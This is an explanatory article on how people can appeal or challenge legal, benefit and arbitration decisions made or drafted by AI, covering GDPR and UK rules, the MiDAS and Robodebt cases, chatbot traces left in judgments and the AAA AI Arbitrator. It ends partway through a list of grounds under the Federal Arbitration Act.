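# Appeals against legal decisions made by AI, and whether one language model can review another's ruling

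## What an appeal does and how AI comes to decide legal matters

An appeal is a request that someone other than the first decision-maker re-examine a decision, with the power to change it. The first instance is the stage at which a case gets its first decision. A county court judge decides at first instance, and so do a benefits officer, an arbitrator hired by two companies, and the complaints desk of an online marketplace. The loser's options after the decision differ a good deal between these four.

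Software has moved into that first stage. Many judges now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise files, a few courts are testing tools that draft rulings, and some private platforms close disputes without involving a person. The newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read the parties' submissions and write a reasoned ruling. Someone who loses a case decided by such a system still needs a way to contest the result. The cheapest reviewer may well be another language model, so it matters what an appeal should achieve.

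### Appeal, reconsideration and judicial review

In an invented case, a public body pays a disability benefit to anyone who cannot cook a simple meal safely. Mrs Hale has epilepsy, with a seizure every couple of months, and has twice burned herself at the stove. An official refuses her claim because she cooks without trouble on most days. She can challenge the refusal by roughly the same route as a claimant in Britain.

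She starts by asking for reconsideration, in which a second official at the department that refused her reads the file, often with the same guidance. This costs little and catches mistakes such as a lost letter or a wrong date, but the department is still reviewing its own decision.

If the refusal stands, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, a judicial body independent of the department. The tribunal can hear her, take evidence the official never had, and replace the refusal with an award. It decides the merits, meaning whether she qualifies. She can appeal further, to the Upper Tribunal, only on a point of law. Appeals therefore differ in how much weight the reviewer gives to the earlier decision, which lawyers call the standard of review.

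In judicial review, by contrast, a judge asks whether the department acted lawfully: whether it had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required it to consider and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable official. A refusal can meet all these requirements and still be wrong. If Mrs Hale wins, the court will normally cancel the refusal and return the claim to the department, which may then lawfully refuse it again. English courts usually expect a claimant to use an available appeal before asking for judicial review.

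The difference can be decisive when a decision is automated. A person who can only seek judicial review may prove that the department's software never received her hospital letter, and still be unable to get anyone to decide whether she can cook safely.

### What an appeal is for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors. In Mrs Hale's case, the official had not seen the hospital letter about the burns. The tribunal reads it, asks her how her seizures begin, and grants the benefit. Appeals also introduce errors, since a tribunal can overturn a correct refusal. They improve accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

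Appeals also keep the law uniform. Mrs Hale's claim depends on what it means to cook "safely". It could mean that she comes to no harm on most days, or that the risk of serious injury is low every time. If tribunals read the word differently, two people with identical seizures can get different answers. When the Upper Tribunal settles the point, the tribunals below it and the department must follow its ruling. Most of the people who benefit from that ruling never appealed. It helps them because it is public and binding, while a quiet correction to Mrs Hale's file would help only her.

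An appeal can also help the person who loses it. If the tribunal turns Mrs Hale down, she has still put her case to someone with no stake in the department's budget, who had to answer her points and give reasons, and she may be readier to treat the matter as closed. This benefit is harder to measure than an error rate. Senior British judges disagree about how far machines could provide it, and their views are predictions about how people will react. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), expects litigants to gain confidence in machine-made decisions once those prove at least as reliable as human ones. He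 made this argument in a lecture in Sydney in August, reported in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026).

An appeal can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A reviewer could correct most of the mistaken refusals and still leave "safely" with two meanings, or leave Mrs Hale convinced that nobody had listened.

### What a language model does when it "rules" on a file

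Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, who succeeds Vos in November 2026, said in a speech in April 2026 that we now have "machines which at least appear to operate on the basis that ...", without claiming that they do understand it. Tumbridge and Peake quote the remark in *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*.

A language model works by continuing text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a document (often a word or part of one), and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train a model on vast collections of general text, some of it legal, then specialise it with narrower data, and finally build a system around it that adds instructions and filters its inputs and outputs.

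To get a ruling on Mrs Hale's claim, somebody combines the instructions, the legal test, her form and the medical letters into one text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the ruling is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "the claim is" the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.7 and "allowed" 0.3. If the software picks at random in those proportions, the same claim is allowed in about three runs out of ten. If it always picks the most likely token, the result varies less, but a reader of the ruling can't tell how close the decision was.

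A language model generates its reasons and the outcome by the same process, one token at a time. If the instructions call for reasons first, the outcome depends on the reasons the model has already written. Those reasons may be good, but they are not a record of the computation, and a fluent ruling can result from a feature of the case file that does not appear in the ruling.

The model also does not look anything up by itself. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford calls it a "mistaken assumption" to treat a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English". In January 2025, in the South African case *Mavundla v MEC*, Judge E Bezuidenhout found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application for leave to appeal existed. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* recounts that she typed one of the suspect citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly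 said that the case was real and relevant. Suppliers can attach a search of genuine case law, which helps, but Koenecke and colleagues point out that a case may closely match a query's wording and still be legally irrelevant because a later court overruled it.

Information that a model never receives cannot affect its decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, express this in symbols for the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing, and the same point applies to language models. The machine's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts. The judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is what the judge notices but the record lacks, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise such as fatigue. A language model receives a much richer *X* than a risk score does, with whole witness statements instead of an age and a list of convictions, but it still misses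 whatever a judge would notice but nobody wrote down. It does not get tired, although random token selection and accidents of phrasing can add other noise.

### Decisions that AI makes, drafts or assists

How much of this reaches the loser depends on what the person in charge still does.

In an AI-made decision the system sets the outcome and no person decides the case. Vos's example was eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year on its platform, 90% of them without human intervention. (A platform can do that with fixed rules, so the example need not involve a language model.)

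In an AI-drafted decision, the system writes the text or proposes the outcome, and a person signs it. Since February 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles have had access to Learned Hand, a tool that drafts tentative rulings. The judges must review and edit these drafts before adopting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its maker has not yet published the results of its bias and accuracy tests, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

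In an AI-assisted decision, a person decides the case and writes the ruling, and the system helps with secondary tasks. Birss uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies, as he explained in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). The American risk scores are also in this category, though most of them use older statistical methods, not language models.

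Drafting and deciding are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Koenecke and colleagues class drafting an opinion as a legal task and finding liability as a legal judgment, a sensible division as long as the judgment comes first. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has made up his mind. In Los Angeles, the draft can arrive before the judge has settled on a view. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that a tentative ruling from anyone, including a human clerk, "greatly influences" the judge's final decision. The court replies that clerks and research attorneys have always helped with drafts. That is true, but it doesn't address Hochman's objection, which applies to clerks' drafts too.

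Vos doubts that a judge who faces 1,000 machine recommendations will do much except approve them. Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, adds that a more reliable system increases this danger, because people stop checking a machine that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. The Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* reports his warning that the human in the loop could become a rubber stamp.

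The evidence from risk scores so far points the other way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override the scores and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. That should reassure people a little. But a score is one number on one issue, and ignoring it takes less work than rejecting a finished draft, which the judge would then have to replace.

AI assistance is common in late 2026. In a Northwestern University survey that Wu describes, more than 60% of 112 US federal judges had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. These figures cover only the judges who answered, and the 60% includes any who used a tool just once. In England, the judiciary has piloted AI for summaries, transcription, chronologies and document analysis, according to Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach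 to AI use*.

AI-drafted rulings are still limited to pilots and early adopters. Learned Hand's chief executive says courts in ten US states use the product, but that figure covers every use, not just drafting rulings. Lawyers at the Riverside County court mainly use it to write research memos. In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association offers an AI Arbitrator. Vos said in August that AI advice to judges on outcomes is probably "some way ahead" in common law countries (Legal Futures, *Vos*). That is hard to reconcile with practice in Los Angeles, where an AI-drafted tentative ruling already proposes an outcome.

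AI makes many decisions on commercial platforms, if Vos's eBay figure is roughly right, but few in courts. None of the court pilots described here lets AI decide a case. English policy rules this out. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October, commits the judiciary to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Birss says more bluntly elsewhere in the statement that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Vos would want legislation before any machine replaced a judge, and the parties' free and informed consent before a machine decided alone. He thinks small disputes at first instance will be the first that machines decide.

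AI now also assists with appeals. The Michigan Supreme Court has used the AI tool Learned Hand since summer 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal. British immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, may use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and check whether a decision has missed any points, but not to weigh the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

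If a language model refuses Mrs Hale the benefit, she first needs to know where she can contest the decision and whether anyone there has the power to grant it. If a second language model decides the appeal, she will also want to know whether it can catch the first one's mistakes or will tend to repeat them. Human officials and judges get cases wrong too, and the legal system copes by allowing appeals, so the department can fairly ask how much better a machine has to be.

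## Contesting an automated decision by a public body or a company

Suppose the department replaces the official with a language model, and the model refuses Mrs Hale's claim. She can still appeal to the First-tier Tribunal by the same route, because British benefits law lets her appeal against the decision whoever or whatever made it. The Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for its operation. Data protection law may also entitle her to have a person review the refusal.

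Someone who fails an automated check for a loan or a flat usually cannot appeal to a tribunal. The right to a human reviewer may then be the only remedy short of a lawsuit, so it matters who that person is and what the reviewer can change.

### Finding out that a machine decided

A refusal letter may not mention software at all. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation that makes serious decisions by automated means alone must disclose this when it collects the data. In practice that often means a line in a privacy notice that the applicant clicked past months earlier. She can also ask directly. The organisation normally has a month to answer a request for access to personal data, and can take two more if the request is complex. She should ask whether a person considered her case before the decision went out, what that person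 read, and whether he or she was free to decide differently. (A right to have the outcome explained is a separate matter.)

Some newer rules require organisations to disclose their use of automation without being asked. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give its reasons and state whether it used automated means. Canada's federal government requires its departments to give notice that an automated system will be used in making a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require a business to explain in plain language, within 30 days after an adverse decision, what role software played in it.

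The applicant also has to work out which organisation made the decision, and this can be difficult. In a German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

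The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU judges were worried that borrowers would lack protection, because the agency could decline to explain a refusal it had not made, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Since the SCHUFA ruling, it is worth a rejected borrower writing to both the agency and the lender.

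The judgment may also apply to decisions drafted by AI. If an outside supplier's model proposes a refusal and an official signs nearly every proposal, the proposal resembles the SCHUFA score. But the court did not rule on such a case, and a department that runs its own model could argue that its situation is different because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies.

### Who must carry out the review

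Once the applicant knows that a machine made the decision, she needs a rule that entitles her to a review. The main rules differ in whether a second language model could carry out the review alone.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who reviews | Could a second model decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force, amendment pending | A person at the organisation that decided | No, for decisions based on a contract or consent; otherwise it depends on the law that authorises the decision |
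| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) (EU) | In force | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | No |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | In force since 5 February 2026 | A person at the organisation that decided | No, if the applicant asks for a person |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | In force for federal departments | Whoever hears existing challenges | The directive sets no general ban |
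| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 | A trained individual whom the business chooses | No, but the business owes a review only where "commercially reasonable" |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that an organisation makes by automated processing alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect them just as seriously. The Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have not objected. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

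A second model could sort the papers or draft a reply, but human intervention requires a person to take up the case. That person works for the organisation that made the decision, so the applicant gets reconsideration by the same body, as Mrs Hale does from the second official. Public bodies tend to rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The article does not list those measures. Under the GDPR's preamble, they should include human intervention, but the preamble has less legal force than the articles.

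The EU may soon loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights campaigners, objects that the proposal would replace the article's prohibition with a conditional permission. National governments have been more cautious. An April draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions. It also added that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then automate refusals without having to show that its staff could not have made those decisions.

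The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 applies unamended until the talks finish.

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards, and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions. A company may now let software make most significant decisions alone if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because the Act lists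 human intervention and contesting as separate safeguards, a company could perhaps have a model answer the first complaint, as long as anyone who asks for a person gets one.

Mrs Hale has more protection than most, because her claim depends on her epilepsy and the Act sets stricter rules for health data. The department could let a model decide alone if she had explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. Otherwise it would need a law that requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest in using the data. It would probably cite the 1998 Act as that law. She could fairly question whether a 1998 provision about computers is enough to authorise a language model to judge medical evidence.

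All of this applies only if no person had a "meaningful" part in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but lets a minister do so by regulations that Parliament must approve. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by London's local-government technology office (LOTI) and a law firm, advises that human review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

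The standard is different for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may never learn of either step. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision falls outside the rule if an officer could have intervened but didn't.

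Colorado's new law defines the reviewer much more fully. The reviewer must be a trained individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output and not default to that output. This definition could be a useful model for lawmakers elsewhere because it describes what the reviewer has to do.

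The Colorado law also covers more decisions than Article 22. It applies whenever an automated output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person decides. But it exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review. The law would cover a model that recommends a refusal, but presumably not one that drafts the refusal letter after an official has decided.

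Under Colorado's law, a business must provide a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it declines, the law gives the applicant no new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants have a right to correct a wrong income figure, but not the score that the software calculated from it. The law lists public benefits among the fields it covers, but it defines the user of the system as "a person doing business in Colorado", so a state agency might argue that it is exempt.

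Colorado's 2024 AI law would have provided an "appeal", with human review where technically feasible, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the replacement. In late 2026, people in Colorado cannot use the right in either law.

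### Complaints against online platforms

EU law specifically limits the use of software to decide appeals against online platforms' moderation decisions. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms, apart from most small firms, to run a free complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain if a platform removed their post, suspended their account, or left up a post they reported. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

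A platform may therefore have a second model review a complaint and propose an answer, but it cannot rely on the model alone to decide what answer to send. The article does not specify how much the supervising staff must read. A supervisor who only glances at a queue of recommendations could claim to comply, but would probably miss a mistake that both models made unless they opened each complaint.

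The rule covers a platform's decisions about illegal content and breaches of its own terms, but not disputes between buyers and sellers, so most of the eBay disputes that Vos cited are probably outside it. A user who loses the internal complaint can take it to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays that body's fees but does not have to accept its decision, and the user can go to court at any stage.

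### When an official signs

Canada regulates human involvement in automated decisions more closely than it regulates appeals against them. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive creates no new appeal and does not specify who should hear existing ones. Because the directive is an internal government policy, it is harder for an applicant to rely on than a statute.

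The court cases concern Chinook, software that helps Canadian immigration officers process applications. The government denies that Chinook is AI, and an officer signs each decision. An applicant abroad who is refused a visitor visa or work permit generally cannot appeal on the merits and can only seek judicial review.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the court could not find the decision reasonable without an explanation of how machine learning had replaced human input. The Federal Court held that the use of AI was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review whether that decision was fair and reasonable. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) treats the case as a failed attempt to obtain details of the software's part in the decision.

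The applicant in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) argued that the officer had left the decision to Chinook, because her refusal had come quickly and the reasons closely resembled those her relatives received. The judge called this speculation. The family had relied on the same documents, so similar reasons were to be expected. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), which Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* also describes, nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook at all. The court added that an applicant needs "clear evidence" before use of the tool raises a question of fairness.

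Each ruling is defensible on its facts, but together they mean that the next applicant needs clear evidence of what the software did, and the government holds that evidence. Falco, a Toronto litigator, expects that applicants will have to call technical experts and question the officials. He also suggests arguing that people have a legitimate expectation of human oversight, though he notes that no court has tested this. For now, a Canadian applicant is probably better off challenging the decision itself, by showing that the reasons ignore an important document, than trying to prove that a machine wrote them.

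### Deadlines, regulators and courts

Mrs Hale normally has one month to ask for reconsideration and another month after the reply to appeal to the tribunal. Asking for human intervention under data protection law does not by itself extend either deadline. She should ask for reconsideration and human intervention in the same letter, attach the hospital evidence, and appeal on time even if the department is still looking for someone to review the model's work.

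If the organisation ignores a request for a human reviewer, people in Europe can next complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. In cases related to SCHUFA and decided the same day, the Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, not just check that the authority looked at it. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that UK organisations have had to follow a new statutory procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026. It is now natural to complain to the organisation before going to the regulator.

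A regulator can usually make the organisation follow the rules, and can sometimes fine it, but only reconsideration or the tribunal can award Mrs Hale her benefit. If she proves that the department should have given her a human reviewer, she will get one, but that person may refuse her claim again. Some private disputes have a forum comparable to the tribunal. A British borrower, for example, can take a complaint about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable. Its decision binds the bank if the borrower accepts it.

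### MiDAS and the notices that nobody read

All these routes depend on the person hearing about the decision in time, and in Michigan many people did not. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. It flagged differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so wages from before a layoff appeared to overlap with weeks on benefit.

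The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded fraud. The claimant had 30 days to challenge that finding, but the notice could go unseen for the same reasons. The agency could then demand repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the fraud case only when their tax refund failed to arrive.

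The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and about 85% of those, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and about 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the difference does not prove that they halved the error rate. But nearly half of the findings were still wrong when staff took part, which is poor support for relying on human involvement alone.

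Even an excellent appeal body would have helped few of the Michigan claimants accused of fraud, because the period for appealing often ran out before they knew of the accusation. The remedy came years later, through the courts. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages over the lack of due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A deadline that runs from the day the person actually learns of the decision would have protected more of them, and sooner, as would a rule against treating silence as proof of fraud.

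### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

Australians affected by the Robodebt scheme were more likely to know about the decision, and some of them appealed and won. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit records with the tax office's records of their annual income. If a person did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

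An invented example shows the flaw. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The department would then calculate a debt from income she didn't have in those weeks. It applied this averaging automatically to hundreds of thousands of people, without using a language model.

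In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, began to set aside debts based on averaged income. He held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove the debt. Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. The people who had appealed got their debts cancelled or recalculated, but the department kept sending debts based on averages to everyone else.

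It could do so because the tribunal's first-tier decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. The second tier published its decisions, but the department did not appeal Carney's rulings there, so other claimants and their advisers had no public ruling to cite. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before the judge could rule on the method.

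These appeals corrected errors but did nothing to keep the law uniform. Even a very accurate second language model hearing the cases would have cancelled only the same few people's debts, unless someone had the power to apply its rulings to the system that produced the debts. This problem is more pressing with automation because a mistake in a shared formula or set of instructions recurs in every case that meets the same conditions, whereas a careless official affects only the files they handle.

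Averaging ended only after another claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first rulings, the government conceded there that her debt was invalid because it was based on averaged income. When the court approved a class settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

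## Contesting a court judgment or an arbitration award written with AI

Someone who loses in court can normally appeal whether or not the judge used AI, so they do not need the special rights in data protection law. The difficulty is knowing what to argue. Some losing parties have found a line of chatbot dialogue in the judgment and others a precedent that does not exist, and it matters a good deal which of these they raise on appeal.

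An arbitration award is harder to contest than a court judgment because the parties have usually agreed in advance that the arbitrator's decision is final, and courts will rarely consider whether it was right.

### What an appellant has to prove

An appeal court normally looks for an error and asks whether it could have affected the result, rather than trying the case again. Most appeal courts decide points of law for themselves but defer to the first judge on the facts, particularly if that judge heard the witnesses. An appellant therefore has to identify a particular mistake, not just point out that the judge used AI.

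Judges borrowed text long before language models existed. In the Canadian case *Cojocaru* (2013), a trial judge found a hospital and several of its staff liable for a baby's brain injury. He wrote only 47 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs mainly in his own words and copied the rest from the family's written arguments.

The Supreme Court of Canada would not set the judgment aside for the copying alone. It presumed that the judge had done his job, so the defendants had to show that a reasonable observer would conclude he had not. They failed to show this, but when the court examined his individual findings, it overturned liability for everyone except one doctor.

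A Canadian judge who pastes in a chatbot's paragraphs can probably rely on the same presumption until an appeal court decides that AI is different. There is a case for treating it differently, because the family's lawyers knew the file and answered for what they wrote, and the defendants had a chance to reply. The parties have no such chance when a chatbot writes a paragraph after the hearing.

### Chatbot text left in a judgment

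A judge in Oristano, Sardinia, who handles minor civil cases, left part of a chatbot's reply in a judgment against a local company. The chatbot had suggested wording a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, following the approach already chosen. The company appealed, alleging improper use of AI. In 2026 the Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the judgment, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*.

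Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing the evidence and ruling on the case. Applying this rule, the Cagliari judges held that traces of a conversation do not prove that the Oristano judge had delegated any of these decisions. Iannone (2026), who sits on the Naples Court of Appeal, lists the law among the rules that now govern AI in Italian courts, along with recommendations updated in July 2026.

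This leaves the company with a heavy burden, because the surviving fragment fits both a judge who had already decided and wanted help with the wording and a judge who picked one of several answers that the chatbot offered. Only the rest of the conversation could show which happened, and the secrecy of judicial deliberations would probably keep the company from seeing it. The company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court, where it plans to argue that copying the dialogue into the judgment was itself a serious error.

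In October 2025 the criminal appeal court in Esquel, in southern Argentina, had taken the opposite view. A trial judge had convicted a man of robbery, and the written judgment included a line, evidently from a chatbot, offering a revised section ready to copy and paste. The appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. It could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own, and a defendant has a right to have a judge decide the case and explain the decision.

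The courts differed over which side should lose when it is unclear whether the judge let AI decide the case. In Cagliari the company had to prove that the judge had done so, while in Esquel the possibility was enough. This may be partly because the Esquel case was criminal, and the state has to justify a conviction. The Esquel approach protects the losing party better, but it can put witnesses through a second trial even when the first judge decided the case properly.

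In both appeals, the court had evidence of AI use to examine only because a judge had carelessly copied a chatbot's remarks into the ruling. A judge who let a chatbot decide everything and then deleted its remarks would leave no such evidence.

### Cases that do not exist

A ruling that relies on an invented precedent is much easier to challenge. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia, a woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publishing a notice. The trial court refused in an order that relied on nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts.

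The appeal court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500 because her brief on appeal cited more cases that were fictitious or irrelevant. The judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI, but the wife did not have to prove this, only that the cases were missing from the law reports, which takes a few minutes to check in a legal database.

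She won only a hearing, at which the trial court would have to apply real law, and that law might still favour her husband.

A language model can also misstate a real case, misread an exhibit or skip an argument, and an appellant can prove these errors from the judgment and the file, as they could if a person had made them. So an appellant who finds chatbot text in a judgment should usually argue the error first and use the text to explain it. Challenging the use of AI alone makes sense mainly when the reasons are so thin, or so plainly copied, that nobody can tell what the judge decided.

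Sometimes an appeal is unnecessary. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Both later said their staff had used AI tools for drafting. Asking a judge to correct a ruling costs little, but the deadline for an appeal may keep running in the meantime.

### Suing the judge

In Nevada, a litigant named Phillips sued the state judge who had ruled in his case, alleging that she had handed the whole decision to AI. Judges in the United States are generally immune from such suits, even for malicious acts, unless the act was not judicial or the judge had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions apply to a ruling made entirely by AI.

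The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the suit in *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026). She held that issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work, and that Phillips had cited no law to show that using AI took the state judge outside her jurisdiction. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether doing so would have been allowed. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who found the decision, noted that Phillips could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

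A complaint may get the judge disciplined, but it does not overturn the judgment. Judicial immunity exists largely to steer unhappy litigants towards an appeal, so anyone who spends the appeal period preparing a lawsuit against the judge may lose both the lawsuit and the chance to appeal.

### How the AI Arbitrator produces an award

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Both parties have to opt in. In May 2026 the service took only two-party construction disputes with claims of up to $25,000, decided on documents alone, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

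Suppose, in an invented case, that a roofer claims $20,000 for extra work. The contractor says it never approved the work in writing. The roofer has an email approving it, which he files as exhibit 14. The case then goes through these steps:

1. The roofer uploads his exhibits and legal authorities. The system writes a description of each, which he can edit, and the contractor files its answer.
2. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and either side may object to the choice.
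3. The system summarises the claims, the two positions and the main issues, and adds a timeline. Both sides check this and send comments.
4. The arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, and edits the system's list of key issues.
5. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
6. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, changes whatever needs changing, and issues it.

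If the summary leaves out the email in exhibit 14, the roofer can object at the third step. If the system overlooks the email when it later analyses the issues, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. The parties never see the analyses or the draft award, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains, so the roofer learns of the error only after the award is final. Litigants in Los Angeles are better placed because they can usually read a tentative ruling and argue against it before the judge adopts it.

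The American Arbitration Association (AAA) makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting its AI arbitrator's errors, according to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and its own early figures show costs 35% to 45% lower and cases 20% to 25% faster. A losing party would learn more from how often arbitrators change the system's drafts than from figures on cost and speed.

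### Why courts rarely overturn an award

Suppose the arbitrator misses the email too, and the roofer loses. Arbitration rules typically let him ask for the correction of a clerical or arithmetical slip, but not for a second look at the merits. He can go to court, where section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on arbitration, sets out four grounds for cancelling an award:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
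- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- the arbitrators were guilty of misconduct that harmed a party's rights, such as refusing to hear important evidence;
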